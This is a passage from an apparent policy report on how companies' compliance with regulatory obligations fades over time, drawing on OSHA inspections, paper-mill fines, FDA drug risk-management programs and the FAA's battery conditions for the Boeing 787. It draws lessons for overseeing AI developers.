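Checking the reports helps. OSHA later audited a random sample of employers' injury reports against their internal logs and imposed large fines for inaccurate ones. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports that those audits found little misreporting. But they could not catch injuries that workers never told their employers about. AI incident reports have the same limit, since they cover only incidents the developer finds.

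*Companies and regulators rewrite goals to match what the companies can meet.* A developer might agree to review 95% of suspicious accounts within a day but manage only 70%. It can hire more reviewers, or it can persuade the regulator that 70% is a realistic target. If the regulator agrees, the next report will show full compliance, although the developer's performance hasn't changed. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a model by Langbein and Kerwin in which companies resist complying because holding out at least postpones their costs and may win them an easier requirement. Some targets are unrealistic, so changing one is not always a sign of decay. But small concessions can add up to a large one that no authority would have approved openly.

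*People come to rely on the product, so the threat to withdraw it stops being believable.* In the deterrence model, this reduces the penalty, not the chance of detection. Ayres and Braithwaite explain that many regulators have only one strong power, which is to suspend or cancel a licence. Taking a television station off the air, for example, is so drastic that a regulator can hardly ever do it, and the station knows this. The problem would grow as an AI model became more successful. A regulator could fairly easily withdraw a new model with a few thousand users. Five years later, hospitals and tax offices might have built their systems on it, and withdrawing it could hurt them more than it hurt the developer.

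*Staff who remember the reason for a rule leave.* The evidence for this is indirect. Mendeloff and Gray (2005), in *Inside the black box*, found that safety inspections also reduced injuries unrelated to the rules that inspectors had cited. They suggest that firms deal with problems one after another, and that an inspection works partly by making managers give safety in general a higher priority. If so, some of the benefit depends on particular people and can disappear when they change jobs. Their successors may know that they have to file a form every January but not which accident led to the requirement.

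Turnover at the regulator can weaken compliance too. An official who negotiated an obligation knows which promises the company made reluctantly and where it cut corners last time. Unless the official writes this down before leaving, the company will soon know far more about the obligation's history than the regulator does.

### How long fines and inspections change behaviour

Shimshack and Ward's study of paper mills provides some of the best evidence on how quickly deterrence fades. They used monthly pollution reports from 1990 to 1996 to estimate how a fine affected later violations by all the mills in the same state. They controlled for inspections, formal warnings, season, mill size and local economic conditions.

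One additional fine reduced the probability of a violation across the state by about 64% in the following year, but by only about 27% in the second year. Nearly all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation, since other mills responded almost as strongly as the mill that was fined. An extra inspection had a smaller effect that faded faster. Its second-year estimate was one-sixth of the first-year estimate and was not statistically significant. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect in either year.

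The estimates rest on just 24 fines, and the estimated effect of a fine in its second year is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A regulator should probably treat 27% as optimistic. If so, companies may stop worrying faster than the worked example assumes, where the chance of detection falls by a fifth each year.

The mills learned quickly from one another, which is encouraging for AI because its few leading developers watch each other closely. If one were fined, the rest would almost certainly notice. Inspections can also affect workplaces that weren't inspected. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, a study of randomly assigned OSHA visits, found that inspecting one workplace reduced injury rates at the same company's other sites by about 2%.

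Gray and Mendeloff asked whether OSHA inspections in later years worked as well as earlier ones, rather than how the effect of a single inspection wore off. They matched OSHA's inspection records to injury data from thousands of manufacturing plants in three periods. They compared the yearly change in injuries at plants inspected in the current year or the previous three years with the change at plants not inspected in that time.

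*The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979–1998* (Gray and Mendeloff, 2005) estimates that inspections that led to a penalty reduced injuries serious enough to disrupt work by about 19% in 1979–85, 11% in 1987–91, and 1% in 1992–98. The last estimate is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect shrank for nearly every group of plants in the study.

Gray and Mendeloff could not fully explain the decline. Repeated visits to the same plant might have become less useful, but earlier research suggested that most of this loss occurs within the first few visits, and OSHA had already been inspecting for almost a decade when the first period began. Many safety standards dated from the 1960s or earlier and might have become irrelevant to modern factories, but inspectors were finding about twice as many violations per visit in the later periods. Employers had also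 begun to record more injured workers as being on restricted duties instead of absent. Inspections had never reduced injuries of that sort, so their growth could account for about a third of the decline, but only arithmetically.

The injury rate in American manufacturing fell by about 25% during the 1990s, even as inspections became less effective. Gray and Mendeloff suggest that the rising cost of compensating injured workers may have given employers their own reasons to prevent accidents. That would have left less for inspectors to add, which could help explain the 1% figure.

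There is also good evidence that the effect of an inspection can last. From 2001 to 2010, OSHA listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates each year. When a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, software chose some at random. The chosen workplaces were otherwise similar to those passed over, so this was close to a scientific experiment. Johnson and colleagues found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%.

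The size of this effect is uncertain. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the research, puts it at 4% over about four years and calls the result "highly suggestive" because it narrowly missed statistical significance. The summary describes its estimate as conservative because about a quarter of the workplaces that OSHA had not chosen were inspected within the next three years anyway, which made the two groups more similar. Both figures are averages over several years, so they don't show whether most of the benefit came early.

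Even so, the experiment makes it hard to argue that inspections no longer work. The type of duty may explain part of the difference between the workplace and paper-mill results. An employer that fits a guard to a dangerous machine has little reason to remove it, whereas a mill has to control its pollution every month. Many AI obligations resemble the mill's. A developer may have to build an incident-logging system only once, but it has to keep paying people to investigate the incidents, and it can cut that budget in any year.

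Company size also affects how firms respond to enforcement. *When and Why Do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) found that paper mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections than other mills, and more to other enforcement actions. Gray and Mendeloff likewise found weaker effects at the largest plants. The leading AI developers are mostly large companies, so visits and requests for documents may achieve little unless penalties sometimes follow.

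### Cooperation backed by escalation

Ayres and Braithwaite argue for "responsive regulation", in which the regulator begins with persuasion rather than fines, punishes a company that takes advantage of this, and returns to cooperation once the company complies again. The approach borrows from "tit-for-tat", a game theory strategy of cooperating until the other player cheats, retaliating, and forgiving them once they stop.

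*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes the regulator's options as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the bottom, where an inspector persuades a company to comply. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then brings a criminal prosecution, then suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. Each step makes the threat of the next more credible. If a product is too important to withdraw, the regulator still has several other penalties it could realistically use.

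Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that regulators try persuasion first, partly because it is cheaper than going to court, so the same budget covers more companies. Treating conscientious managers as criminals can also destroy the goodwill that made them comply, and may push a whole industry into organised resistance. Friendly inspectors learn more too. At nearly every nursing-home inspection in the United States and Australia, a member of staff gave the inspectors a useful tip. Over a long period, such tips could matter as much as the size of the fine, because they help keep the chance of detection from falling.

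The argument that this approach outperforms fines alone is stronger than the evidence for it. A study of 96 Australian regulators identified a group that had enormous powers but almost never used them, which Ayres and Braithwaite call "benign big guns". In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite argues that such regulators can rely on persuasion because they can impose severe penalties, provided they also have a range of lesser sanctions. But the data could not show whether the 96 agencies achieved their goals. Regulators that never punish anyone may have scared companies into complying, or they may have given up on enforcement.

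Formal warnings failed to change the behaviour of paper mills, an industry in which fines were rare. Ayres and Braithwaite could fairly reply that this isn't evidence against their pyramid, because a warning works only when companies expect something worse to follow. But that means the lower levels of the pyramid depend on the regulator sometimes using the upper ones. After a decade without a fine, companies may treat a warning letter as routine paperwork.

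Escalation also requires the regulator to notice that a company has stopped cooperating. A forgiving official who checks nothing will stay lenient with a company that is cheating. Responsive regulation can make better use of the breaches a regulator finds, and may bring in more tips, but someone must still keep checking compliance. It works best when the regulator and the company expect to deal with each other again. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion will fail with a company that cares only about profit and meets the regulator just once. A developer about to leave the business comes close to that case.

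## How well have drug risk-management programs held up?

Drug safety programs offer good evidence of how continuing duties work in practice, because sponsors must report on them regularly to the FDA and federal investigators have reviewed the files twice. Most reports arrived on time, but they often contained too little information for the FDA to judge whether a program was working, and the FDA was slow to respond to them.

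### How a REMS works

Congress created Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS) in 2007, after researchers linked the painkiller Vioxx to many deaths from heart attack and stroke. *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2013) explains the REMS process. The report is by the Office of Inspector General, the watchdog for the US Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA.

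The FDA can demand a REMS before or after it approves a drug. Before approval, it has to consider how many people are likely to take the drug and for how long, how serious their illness is, how much the drug is expected to help, how bad its side effects might be, and whether its active ingredient is new to the American market. After approval, it can demand a REMS only if it has new safety information. For instance, it required one for the antidepressant Wellbutrin after reports of suicide-related events among people taking it to stop smoking.

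The lightest programs consist of a medication guide, a leaflet that patients receive with the drug. Under a communication plan, the sponsor also warns doctors about the risks, by letter or through professional societies. Under the heaviest requirements, called "elements to assure safe use", the FDA can restrict prescribing to doctors with special training or certification, and dispensing to certified pharmacies or to places such as hospitals. It can also require continued monitoring, enrolment in a registry, or proof that a patient can take the drug safely, such as a blood test. It may impose these elements only on a drug that it would otherwise reject or take off the market, and they must not unduly burden patients' access to it.

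The sponsor is responsible for the program, but doctors and pharmacists do much of the work, and the sponsor does not employ them. An AI developer that has to limit how its customers use a model is in a similar position.

Once the FDA decides that a drug needs a REMS, the sponsor proposes one and negotiates the details with the agency. The FDA's approval letter includes an assessment plan, which lists the data the sponsor should collect, such as the number of patients in a registry or the results of a survey. In 2013, the assessment plan was not enforceable, so the FDA could penalize a sponsor for ignoring the REMS but not for leaving out data that would show whether the REMS worked.

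For a brand-name drug, the standard timetable requires a REMS assessment by 18 months, three years and seven years after approval. The FDA often asks for one every six or twelve months when the risks are especially serious. After three years, it can cancel the timetable if it finds that the sponsor is managing the risks adequately, and the REMS can then stay in force with no more reports due. Even without a cancellation, the standard timetable has no dates after the seventh year, so a long-lived program could easily continue without up-to-date evidence about it unless the FDA asks for more.

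The FDA's *Review of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Assessment Reports* (2024), a manual for its staff, sets out how to handle an assessment report. An analyst has 15 days to check whether anything is missing. If something is, the FDA should write to the sponsor within 30 days of receiving the report. A team then drafts a review, and a wider group meets by day 150 to discuss whether the REMS is meeting its goals, whether it needs changes and whether the drug still needs it. The FDA should reply to the sponsor within 180 days, though it can extend this deadline.

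Two details of the procedure could matter over the long term. If a report is overdue and the sponsor also misses the new date the FDA sets, the manual directs the offices involved to discuss "next steps" but does not list any. Staff can also cancel the meeting if the draft review shows that a program is meeting its goals and raises no other concerns. The meeting's agenda includes whether the drug still needs a REMS, so canceling it could remove the most obvious chance to consider whether a successful program could end.

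### The Inspector General's 2013 findings

The FDA approved 199 risk evaluation and mitigation strategies (REMS) from 2008 to 2011, and by the end of 2011 it no longer required 100 of them. This was not a sign of decay, since 92 of the 100 had consisted only of a medication guide, which the FDA can require without a REMS. The FDA had at first attached a REMS to every drug that needed a guide, but in November 2011 it published guidance on when a guide alone would be enough. Only one of the 32 programs with elements to assure safe use had ended.

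Most of the programs that remain are demanding. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* reports that 63 drugs or drug classes had a REMS in May 2023, and 59 of them had elements to assure safe use.

The investigators examined the most recent assessment for each of 49 programs. Twenty-three left out information that the FDA had requested. One sponsor, for example, did not report how many pharmacies had lost authorization to dispense its drug because they broke the program's rules. In just 6 of the 23 cases, the FDA's reviewers recommended telling the sponsor that its report was incomplete.

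Ten assessments were 3 to 70 days late, with a median of 17 days. Seven lacked an evaluation, required by law, of whether the elements to assure safe use were meeting their goal. The FDA could act in both situations, but by the time of the study it had never taken enforcement action over an assessment.

The investigators relied on the FDA's own reviewers to say whether each program was meeting its goals.

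| Heaviest element in the program | Programs reviewed | Met every goal | Missed at least one goal | FDA could not tell | FDA did not say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication guide | 11 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Communication plan | 19 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Elements to assure safe use | 19 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| All programs | 49 | 7 | 21 | 17 | 4 |

These results are bad, but the count of 7 successes among 49 programs may understate how many protected patients, because a program had to meet all its goals to count as a success. The most common failure, in 14 of the 21 programs that fell short, was that patients knew too little about the risks, and such patients may still take the drug safely. The 17 programs that the FDA could not judge are more worrying. In eight of them the sponsor had left out necessary information, and in five the FDA doubted the quality of the sponsor's surveys. The FDA was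 partly to blame for the poor surveys, because its assessment plans did not specify how many people sponsors had to survey.

The best evidence on change over time comes from 11 programs in which the FDA had found problems at the previous assessment. Of the 22 deficiencies it had identified, such as doctors not following the program's rules, 19 remained at the next assessment. Reporting a problem to the regulator therefore rarely led anyone to fix it before the next report, though these programs had not necessarily got worse.

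The FDA did not meet its own obligations either. It aimed to review each assessment within 60 days unless it was discussing changes to the REMS with the sponsor. It missed that target in 28 of 29 cases, though the median review took only 69 days. The law also required it to evaluate the elements to assure safe use of at least one drug every year. By the end of 2011 it had done this once, for the acne drug isotretinoin. The FDA said it had been busy setting up the programs, and that a REMS has to run for a while before anyone can evaluate it properly.

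### What became of the recommendations

The HHS Office of Inspector General made seven recommendations, and the FDA agreed to six. The seventh was that the FDA ask Congress for authority to enforce assessment plans. The FDA said it should consider this if another chance to change the law arose.

The FDA had carried out four of the HHS Office of Inspector General's seven recommendations by April 2020. The office marked the recommendations on enforcement authority and timely reviews "Closed Implemented" on 31 March 2025, twelve years after making them.

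That label means less than it seems to, because the office had told the FDA to *seek* authority, which the FDA could do whether or not Congress granted it. As for timeliness, the FDA extended its target for a review from 60 days in 2013 to 180 days in the 2024 manual. At least 25 of the 28 late reviews in the 2013 study would have been on time under the longer target. Sixty days may never have been realistic for complicated data, but the change made more reviews count as on time without making them any faster. The FDA rewrote its own goal in the same way that a regulator might let a company rewrite one.

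The manual does address one of the worst findings. It instructs staff to treat everything in the assessment plan as required and to write to the sponsor if anything is missing, a step reviewers had rarely recommended before.

### Training doctors to prescribe long-acting opioids

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020) followed two opioid programs from their approval through 2017, so it better shows how obligations change over several years. The larger program covered extended-release and long-acting opioids, which treat severe, continuous pain. The FDA approved the program in 2012 to reduce addiction, overdoses and deaths from inappropriate prescribing and misuse.

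The program's main component was training for doctors and other prescribers. Manufacturers had to pay for the courses, but prescribers did not have to take them. The FDA set targets for the total number trained.

| Assessment | Target | Prescribers trained | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 80,000 | 37,512 | 47% |
| 48 months | 160,000 | 66,881 | 42% |
| 60 months | 192,000 | 88,316 | 46% |

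The final target was 320,000, the estimated number of people who had prescribed these drugs in a single year. After five years, the program had reached about 28% of that number.

Since the manufacturers missed the first target by about as much as the last, the shortfall looks more like a result of weak design than of declining compliance. They said that prescribers had many other opioid courses to choose from and could not tell which ones belonged to the REMS. That is plausible, since a company can't make a doctor attend a course it pays for. The FDA told the investigators that a program may miss its goals through no fault of the manufacturer, and as of September 2019 it had not found a violation of either opioid program. But a target can't be enforced if nobody is responsible for missing it.

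The FDA also struggled to establish whether the program was reducing harm. In 2015, manufacturers reported that both prescribing and serious harm had fallen. The FDA found that both declines had begun before the program did, so it could not attribute them to the REMS. Citeline's *Opioid REMS*, a trade-press account of one evaluation, reports that the FDA found little evidence of changes in safety outcomes but no proof that the program had been ineffective.

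The FDA's checking got worse over time. In 2015 it finished one review a month after its target, which by then was six months. It took more than a year to review the next assessment, and in July 2016 it asked manufacturers to find better data and use different methods. The following assessment was due five weeks later, so they submitted it using the methods the FDA had just rejected. The FDA had not finished reviewing that one when another arrived in June 2017. It decided to comment on both together, and did so two months late. Manufacturers therefore could not correct the problems in their fourth-year assessment until their sixth-year one.

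The manufacturers sent their assessments on time throughout this period, so anyone who checked only whether the reports had arrived would have thought the system was working.

In September 2018, the FDA changed the program's goal from reducing harm to educating prescribers and other health workers about treating pain. It also extended the program to immediate-release opioids, greatly increasing the number of prescriptions it covered. The new goal is much easier to measure, but as the HHS Office of Inspector General points out, educating prescribers does not necessarily reduce misuse. The change was a formal, public decision, so it doesn't fit the definition of compliance decay. It still had one of the same effects, because it removed the requirement to show that the program reduced harm, after four years in which the FDA could not tell whether it did.

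Training also remained voluntary. An FDA advisory committee had voted almost unanimously in 2016 to make it mandatory, and the HHS Office of Inspector General recommended the same in 2020. The FDA refused, arguing that mandatory training would discourage some doctors from prescribing the drugs and leave patients without pain relief. The office closed its recommendation in April 2024 as having an "Acceptable Alternative".

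### Fentanyl for patients who could not safely take it

The other opioid program was much stricter. It covered fast-acting fentanyl products that dissolve in the mouth or are sprayed into the nose. They are 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine, and the FDA has approved them only for sudden flares of pain in cancer patients who are opioid-tolerant, meaning they take strong opioids around the clock. In anyone else, the drug can cause life-threatening breathing problems. Doctors and pharmacists had to complete training and enrol, and each patient had to sign an agreement with the prescriber.

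*Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, by Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, draws on 4,877 pages of FDA documents about the program, obtained through a freedom-of-information request. Most prescribers who answered the manufacturers' surveys knew the central rule, that patients who are not opioid-tolerant should not receive these products. Five years in, 88% answered correctly. But only about 6% of the prescribers contacted over the years responded before the surveys closed, and they may have been unusually conscientious.

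Insurance claims suggested that many doctors were not following the rule. In its third-year review, the FDA asked the manufacturers to analyse claims data, and their next assessment found that 12,916 of 25,322 patients, or 51%, were not opioid-tolerant. (The HHS Office of Inspector General gives 42% for the same assessment.) A year later, the share of patients who were not opioid-tolerant ranged from 35% to 55% depending on the product.

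The program's own system for catching doctors who broke the rules relied on sources such as help-line calls and reports from the companies involved. In the second-year assessment and every later one that Rollman and colleagues examined, this system recorded no cases of a doctor prescribing the drug to a patient who was not opioid-tolerant. They also found no report of the program removing a doctor for inappropriate prescribing. The claims data could miss opioids that a patient had obtained without insurance, but that could hardly explain a gap between zero and nearly 13,000. The manufacturers' system depended on people reporting problems voluntarily, whereas pharmacies file insurance claims to get paid.

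The FDA had also weakened one of the program's safeguards early on. The original patient agreement required the doctor to state, "My patient is opioid tolerant." After the first-year assessment, manufacturers and some doctors complained that this restricted clinical judgment, and the FDA changed the form so that doctors only confirmed that they understood what opioid tolerance means. After the change, a doctor could knowingly prescribe fentanyl to a patient who was not opioid tolerant without lying on the form.

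In December 2017, the FDA concluded that the TIRF REMS program was not meeting its overall goal. The agency announced tougher rules in March 2019, more than three years after it received the first claims analysis. Doctors would have to document opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and a registry would track every outpatient. *FDA Takes First Steps to Modify TIRF REMS Program* (Brennan, 2019) notes that the announcement followed an advisory committee meeting and the study by Rollman and colleagues, published the month before. The manufacturers' new program was still under FDA review when the Inspector General reported in September 2020.

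The rewritten goals were also narrower in that they no longer said doctors should prescribe the drugs "only to appropriate patients", a phrase that had covered both the cancer requirement and opioid tolerance. The FDA said it had never intended the program to stop doctors from prescribing the drugs for other kinds of pain, which is generally legal.

*Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl Prescribing* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) reports a more encouraging result. The team, which included FDA staff, examined prescriptions from 2010 to 2014 under Medicare, the US public insurance program for older and disabled people, and compared trends before and after the program started in March 2012. Prescribing of transmucosal fentanyl fell by 27% immediately when the program started, while opioid prescribing in general did not change.

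After about a year, prescribing began to rise again, and from mid-2013 it was close to its old level, even though fewer doctors were prescribing the drugs. Fleischman and colleagues note that the rise coincided with the success of Subsys, a new fentanyl spray whose maker reportedly marketed it aggressively and helped doctors and patients through the program's paperwork. In 2019, a federal jury convicted executives of that company of bribing doctors to prescribe the spray. The company was one of the manufacturers that jointly ran the program, which was supposed to prevent unsafe prescribing.

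But the share of new patients without known opioid tolerance did not rebound. It averaged 30% before the program, dropped by about six percentage points when the program began, and continued to fall through 2014. The manufacturers' figure was much higher, at 51%, but their analysis covered different patients and defined tolerance differently. Fleischman and colleagues counted people as tolerant if their average dose was high enough over any of several periods of up to 90 days, while the manufacturers looked for a sufficient dose in the week before the fentanyl prescription. Both studies could be right, since the program could have improved prescribing and still left far too many patients at risk.

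Together, they suggest that the program's effect on the total amount of fentanyl faded within about two years, while its effect on who received the drug lasted longer. The training and forms dealt directly with opioid tolerance. Nothing in the program limited total sales, and the companies had an incentive to increase them.

### The case for REMS despite the poor record

Defenders of REMS can point out that the alternative may be no drug at all, so even a program that works badly might leave patients better off than a ban. Fast-acting fentanyl, for example, can be extremely valuable to someone with terminal cancer. The 2013 and 2020 investigations did not measure that benefit.

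The FDA is also right that a program's effects are hard to isolate. While the opioid programs were running, states were expanding databases that track prescriptions and doctors were adopting stricter guidelines. No single reliable national database records every adverse event, and the data that exist can be misleading. According to the manufacturers' data, as many as 57% of 291 deaths linked to fast-acting fentanyl may have involved an unapproved use, but the reason for the prescription was unknown in nearly all of those cases. The FDA also found that abuse rates rose after the program began, but later realized that the underlying data were inflated.

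These difficulties excuse the FDA for not knowing how many lives a REMS saved, but not incomplete assessments, a year-long review or a patient form that no longer covered whether the patient could safely take the drug. Some of the uncertainty was also avoidable. The FDA waited until it had reviewed the manufacturers' fourth-year assessment to ask them to compare opioid tolerance before and after the fentanyl program began. That information would have been much easier to collect at the start than to reconstruct later.

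More openness might also have helped. Rollman and colleagues had to appeal the FDA's redactions to get about a fifth of their documents. According to Citeline's *Drug Safety*, the FDA has since proposed publishing summaries of REMS assessments, which would let outside researchers spot a failing program without a freedom-of-information request.

### Clozapine and formal release

Keeping a REMS for too long can harm patients as well. Clozapine is an antipsychotic for people with severe schizophrenia whom other drugs have not helped. It can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. According to The Medical Letter (2025), a REMS that began in 2015 required prescribers, pharmacies and patients to enrol, and prescribers had to report regular blood test results. Pharmacists had to check the results before dispensing the drug. Patients and caregivers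 told the FDA that the system sometimes prevented people from getting their medicine.

The FDA removed the clozapine REMS on 13 June 2025. The FDA (2025) explained that it had examined whether the risk had changed since it approved the drug in 1989, whether health professionals now understood the risk better, and how far they monitored patients' blood. It reviewed the medical literature and adverse-event reports, and worked with a Boston hospital, the Department of Veterans Affairs and its own monitoring network on further studies, which together covered 20 years of data. The FDA presented the studies to two of its advisory committees in November 2024. Committee members generally agreed that doctors should keep testing patients' blood but no longer needed to document the results through the REMS.

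The drug still carried a risk of neutropenia, which the FDA found is highest in the first months of treatment and never reaches zero. But doctors had learned about the risk through their ordinary training, and the FDA judged that the drug's label and a new medication guide were now enough. The FDA still recommends the blood tests.

This is close to a model of formal release. The FDA recorded its decision, explained it, and gathered evidence from sources other than the companies that would save money. It also separated the precaution that still mattered, the blood test, from the paperwork around it. One drawback is that no central system will show whether doctors gradually stop testing, so the FDA would have to look for that in insurance claims or new studies.

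In *Information on Clozapine* (2025), a notice dated 24 February, the FDA announced that it no longer expected anyone to participate in the program. The REMS remained formally in force for almost four months while the agency openly declined to apply it. This did little harm because the notice was public and a formal decision soon followed. Without that decision, the obligation would have stayed dormant, and a later official might have revived or forgotten it.

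A REMS review can also begin outside the regular assessment cycle. In September 2025, federal health officials announced a study of the program for mifepristone, an abortion drug, after 22 state attorneys general asked for a review, according to Ramachandran and Morten's *Politics, Science, and the Future of FDA Drug Regulation*. Such political pressure could lead the FDA to tighten a program that the evidence supports relaxing, or the reverse. The clozapine decision offers a standard for judging the result, because the FDA published its reasons and discussed the data in public before it acted.

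## How do special conditions bind an aircraft over its life?

A REMS gives a drug company continuing duties, such as paying for training or filing assessments. A special condition mostly sets a standard that an aircraft's design must meet before the FAA approves it, and the standard then stays attached to that approval. This makes the standard legally durable, but checks on the aircraft years later depend on other rules and on how well the FAA uses them.

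### From a gap in the rules to a condition

A new airliner needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of its design. The design has to meet a list of regulations, mostly the ones in force when the manufacturer applied for the certificate. If the list does not adequately cover a novel feature, the FAA adds a special condition under section 21.16 of the federal aviation regulations, and section 11.19 classes that condition as a regulation.

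The Boeing 787's batteries went through each step of this process, as *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) recounts. The report is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents but can't make rules. Boeing applied for the 787's type certificate in March 2003 and told the FAA in September 2004 that it planned to use lithium-ion batteries. One would start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that generates electricity, and another of the same model would serve as the main battery.

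The FAA's rules on aircraft batteries dated from 1965. In 1977 and 1978 the agency added rules for nickel-cadmium batteries, which had caused fires in small aircraft. Lithium-ion cells are more prone to thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature and pressure that can end in fire, and some contain flammable liquid. FAA staff described this gap in the rules in an "issue paper" in March 2006, and the agency published draft conditions for comment in April 2007.

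The Air Line Pilots Association wanted a guarantee that crews could put out a battery fire and that toxic gas would not enter the cabin. The FAA replied that it intended the conditions to prevent such fires, and issued them that September without changes. They required Boeing to:

1. keep cell temperatures and pressures safe during charging, discharging and all but extremely unlikely failures of the charging or monitoring system;
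2. design the batteries so that thermal runaway could not occur;
3. prevent hazardous amounts of explosive or toxic gas from building up;
4. meet the existing fire-protection rules for flammable fluids;
5. stop leaking fluids or gases from seriously damaging nearby structures and equipment;
6. prevent hazardous effects from the heat of a short circuit, in the whole battery or in a single cell;
7. control charging automatically, and disconnect a battery from its charger if it overheated or failed;
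8. warn the crew if a battery needed for safe flight had too little charge for departure; and
9. provide maintenance instructions for measuring battery capacity at intervals and for storing spares.

Only the ninth condition deals directly with what happens after delivery. Even that one governs the contents of a manual, and the airline takes the measurements.

The conditions became part of the legal basis of the 787's type certificate. If Boeing later added another model with the same kind of battery to that certificate, section 21.101 would extend the conditions to it. The FAA would have to write new conditions for another company's aircraft, as it had for the Airbus A380 in 2006.

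The conditions have no end date or review date. A type certificate normally lasts until its holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it. A special condition is therefore strong on two of the six parts of an enforceable obligation, with a very secure legal basis and a clearly named party. But the standard can become outdated. The 787's conditions, for example, do not change automatically if engineers learn more about batteries.

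### The tools that apply after delivery

Under section 21.3 of the regulations, a manufacturer must tell the FAA when it determines that a failure in its product has caused any of the listed events, which include fires caused by faulty equipment and toxic gas in the cabin. The duty applies even if nobody is hurt, which makes it much broader than California's rule on AI incidents. The manufacturer has 24 hours to report after it determines that a listed event occurred, so a company that investigates slowly can report well after the event without missing the deadline.

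A manufacturer also needs a production approval, because a safe design helps little if the factory doesn't follow it. The Office of Inspector General (OIG), the watchdog for the FAA's parent agency, the Department of Transportation, describes the requirements in *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). To hold a production approval, a company must run a quality system with 15 elements, such as control of its tools and suppliers, and the FAA audits it. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate before delivery.

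If an aircraft in service turns out to be unsafe, and others of the same design probably have the same problem, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair, restrict or ground aircraft of that design. The directive applies to whoever operates the aircraft, so it can work even if the manufacturer is uncooperative or has gone out of business. The FAA still uses this power on the 787. In November 2026 it ordered inspections because records of production checks were missing, which raised concerns that lightning could ignite a fuel tank, according to *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records* (Ryan, 2026).

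Regulators usually issue an airworthiness directive after a sign of trouble. Production audits are more regular, but they check whether the aircraft match the approved design. If that design never met a special condition, a factory could pass every audit while building unsafe aircraft.

### How Boeing showed that the battery was safe

Boeing hired the French company Thales to design the 787's power conversion system, and Thales hired the Japanese company GS Yuasa to develop and make the batteries. GS Yuasa and Thales carried out tests and analyses, which Boeing reviewed. The FAA then used Boeing's documents to decide whether the aircraft met each condition.

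Boeing's main evidence was a safety assessment, which is a structured study of what can fail, how badly and how often. It identified two dangers from the battery. Boeing classified a battery fire as catastrophic, which meant that it had to be rarer than once in a billion flight hours. It classified smoke or venting without fire as hazardous, with a limit of once in 10 million hours. (A cell vents when it releases hot gas or liquid to relieve pressure.)

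The assessment concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, so Boeing added several protections against overcharging. The assessment treated a short circuit inside a cell as less dangerous, assuming that the damaged cell would vent but not set off its neighbours.

That assumption relied heavily on one test. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through a fully charged cell in a prototype battery to create a short circuit. The cell heated up and gave off smoke, and the cells next to it became hotter but did not vent. The test took place five months before the FAA proposed its special conditions, and neither the FAA nor its regulations required it.

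For the failure rate, GS Yuasa looked at about 14,000 similar cells it had made for industrial use, none of which had failed in service. From this, Boeing estimated that a 787 battery would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. The NTSB accepts that this statistical method is common, but found no documented comparison of the conditions the two kinds of cell would face. An industrial battery on the ground, for instance, does not go through repeated changes in altitude.

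Two earlier battery failures had also been warnings. In the same month as the nail test, a 787 development battery caught fire while technicians were charging it, and investigators suspected an internal short circuit. In July 2009, a cell in another battery went into thermal runaway during a test of the electrical system. The failure did not spread, but the test was not designed to find out whether it would.

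The FAA approved the 787's design in August 2011, and airlines began receiving the aircraft the next month.

### The failures of January 2013

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston's airport. A mechanic saw flames at the battery for the auxiliary power unit. The passengers and crew had already left, but a firefighter suffered a minor burn. Nine days later, the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 soon after takeoff in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing.

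The NTSB concluded that the Boston fire began with a short circuit inside one cell, which sent the other seven into thermal runaway. This contradicted the main assumptions behind Boeing's assessment.

| Boeing's assumption | Main support | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A short circuit in one cell would not spread to others | One nail test on a prototype | All eight cells in the Boston battery went into thermal runaway |
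| Only overcharging could cause a fire | Analysis of possible failures | The Boston battery caught fire without overcharging |
| A battery would vent about once in 10 million flight hours | No failures among about 14,000 industrial cells | Two batteries vented in fewer than 52,000 flight hours |

Two failures are enough to reject Boeing's estimate, though too few to give a precise rate. If the estimate had been right and the failures independent, the chance of seeing two so early would have been well below 1 in 10,000.

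Later tests showed how much the 2006 result depended on the test's set-up. GS Yuasa had tested the battery at about the temperature of the compartment where it would sit, although the battery's maximum operating temperature was 158°F (70°C). When the NTSB and a testing company repeated the nail test at that maximum, the failure spread to every cell. Japanese investigators then ran three tests. The failure spread in the two where they had connected and electrically grounded the battery as on a real aircraft, including one at only 86°F (30°C), but not in the third, where the battery was ungrounded, as in GS Yuasa's test.

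### A condition in force but not verified

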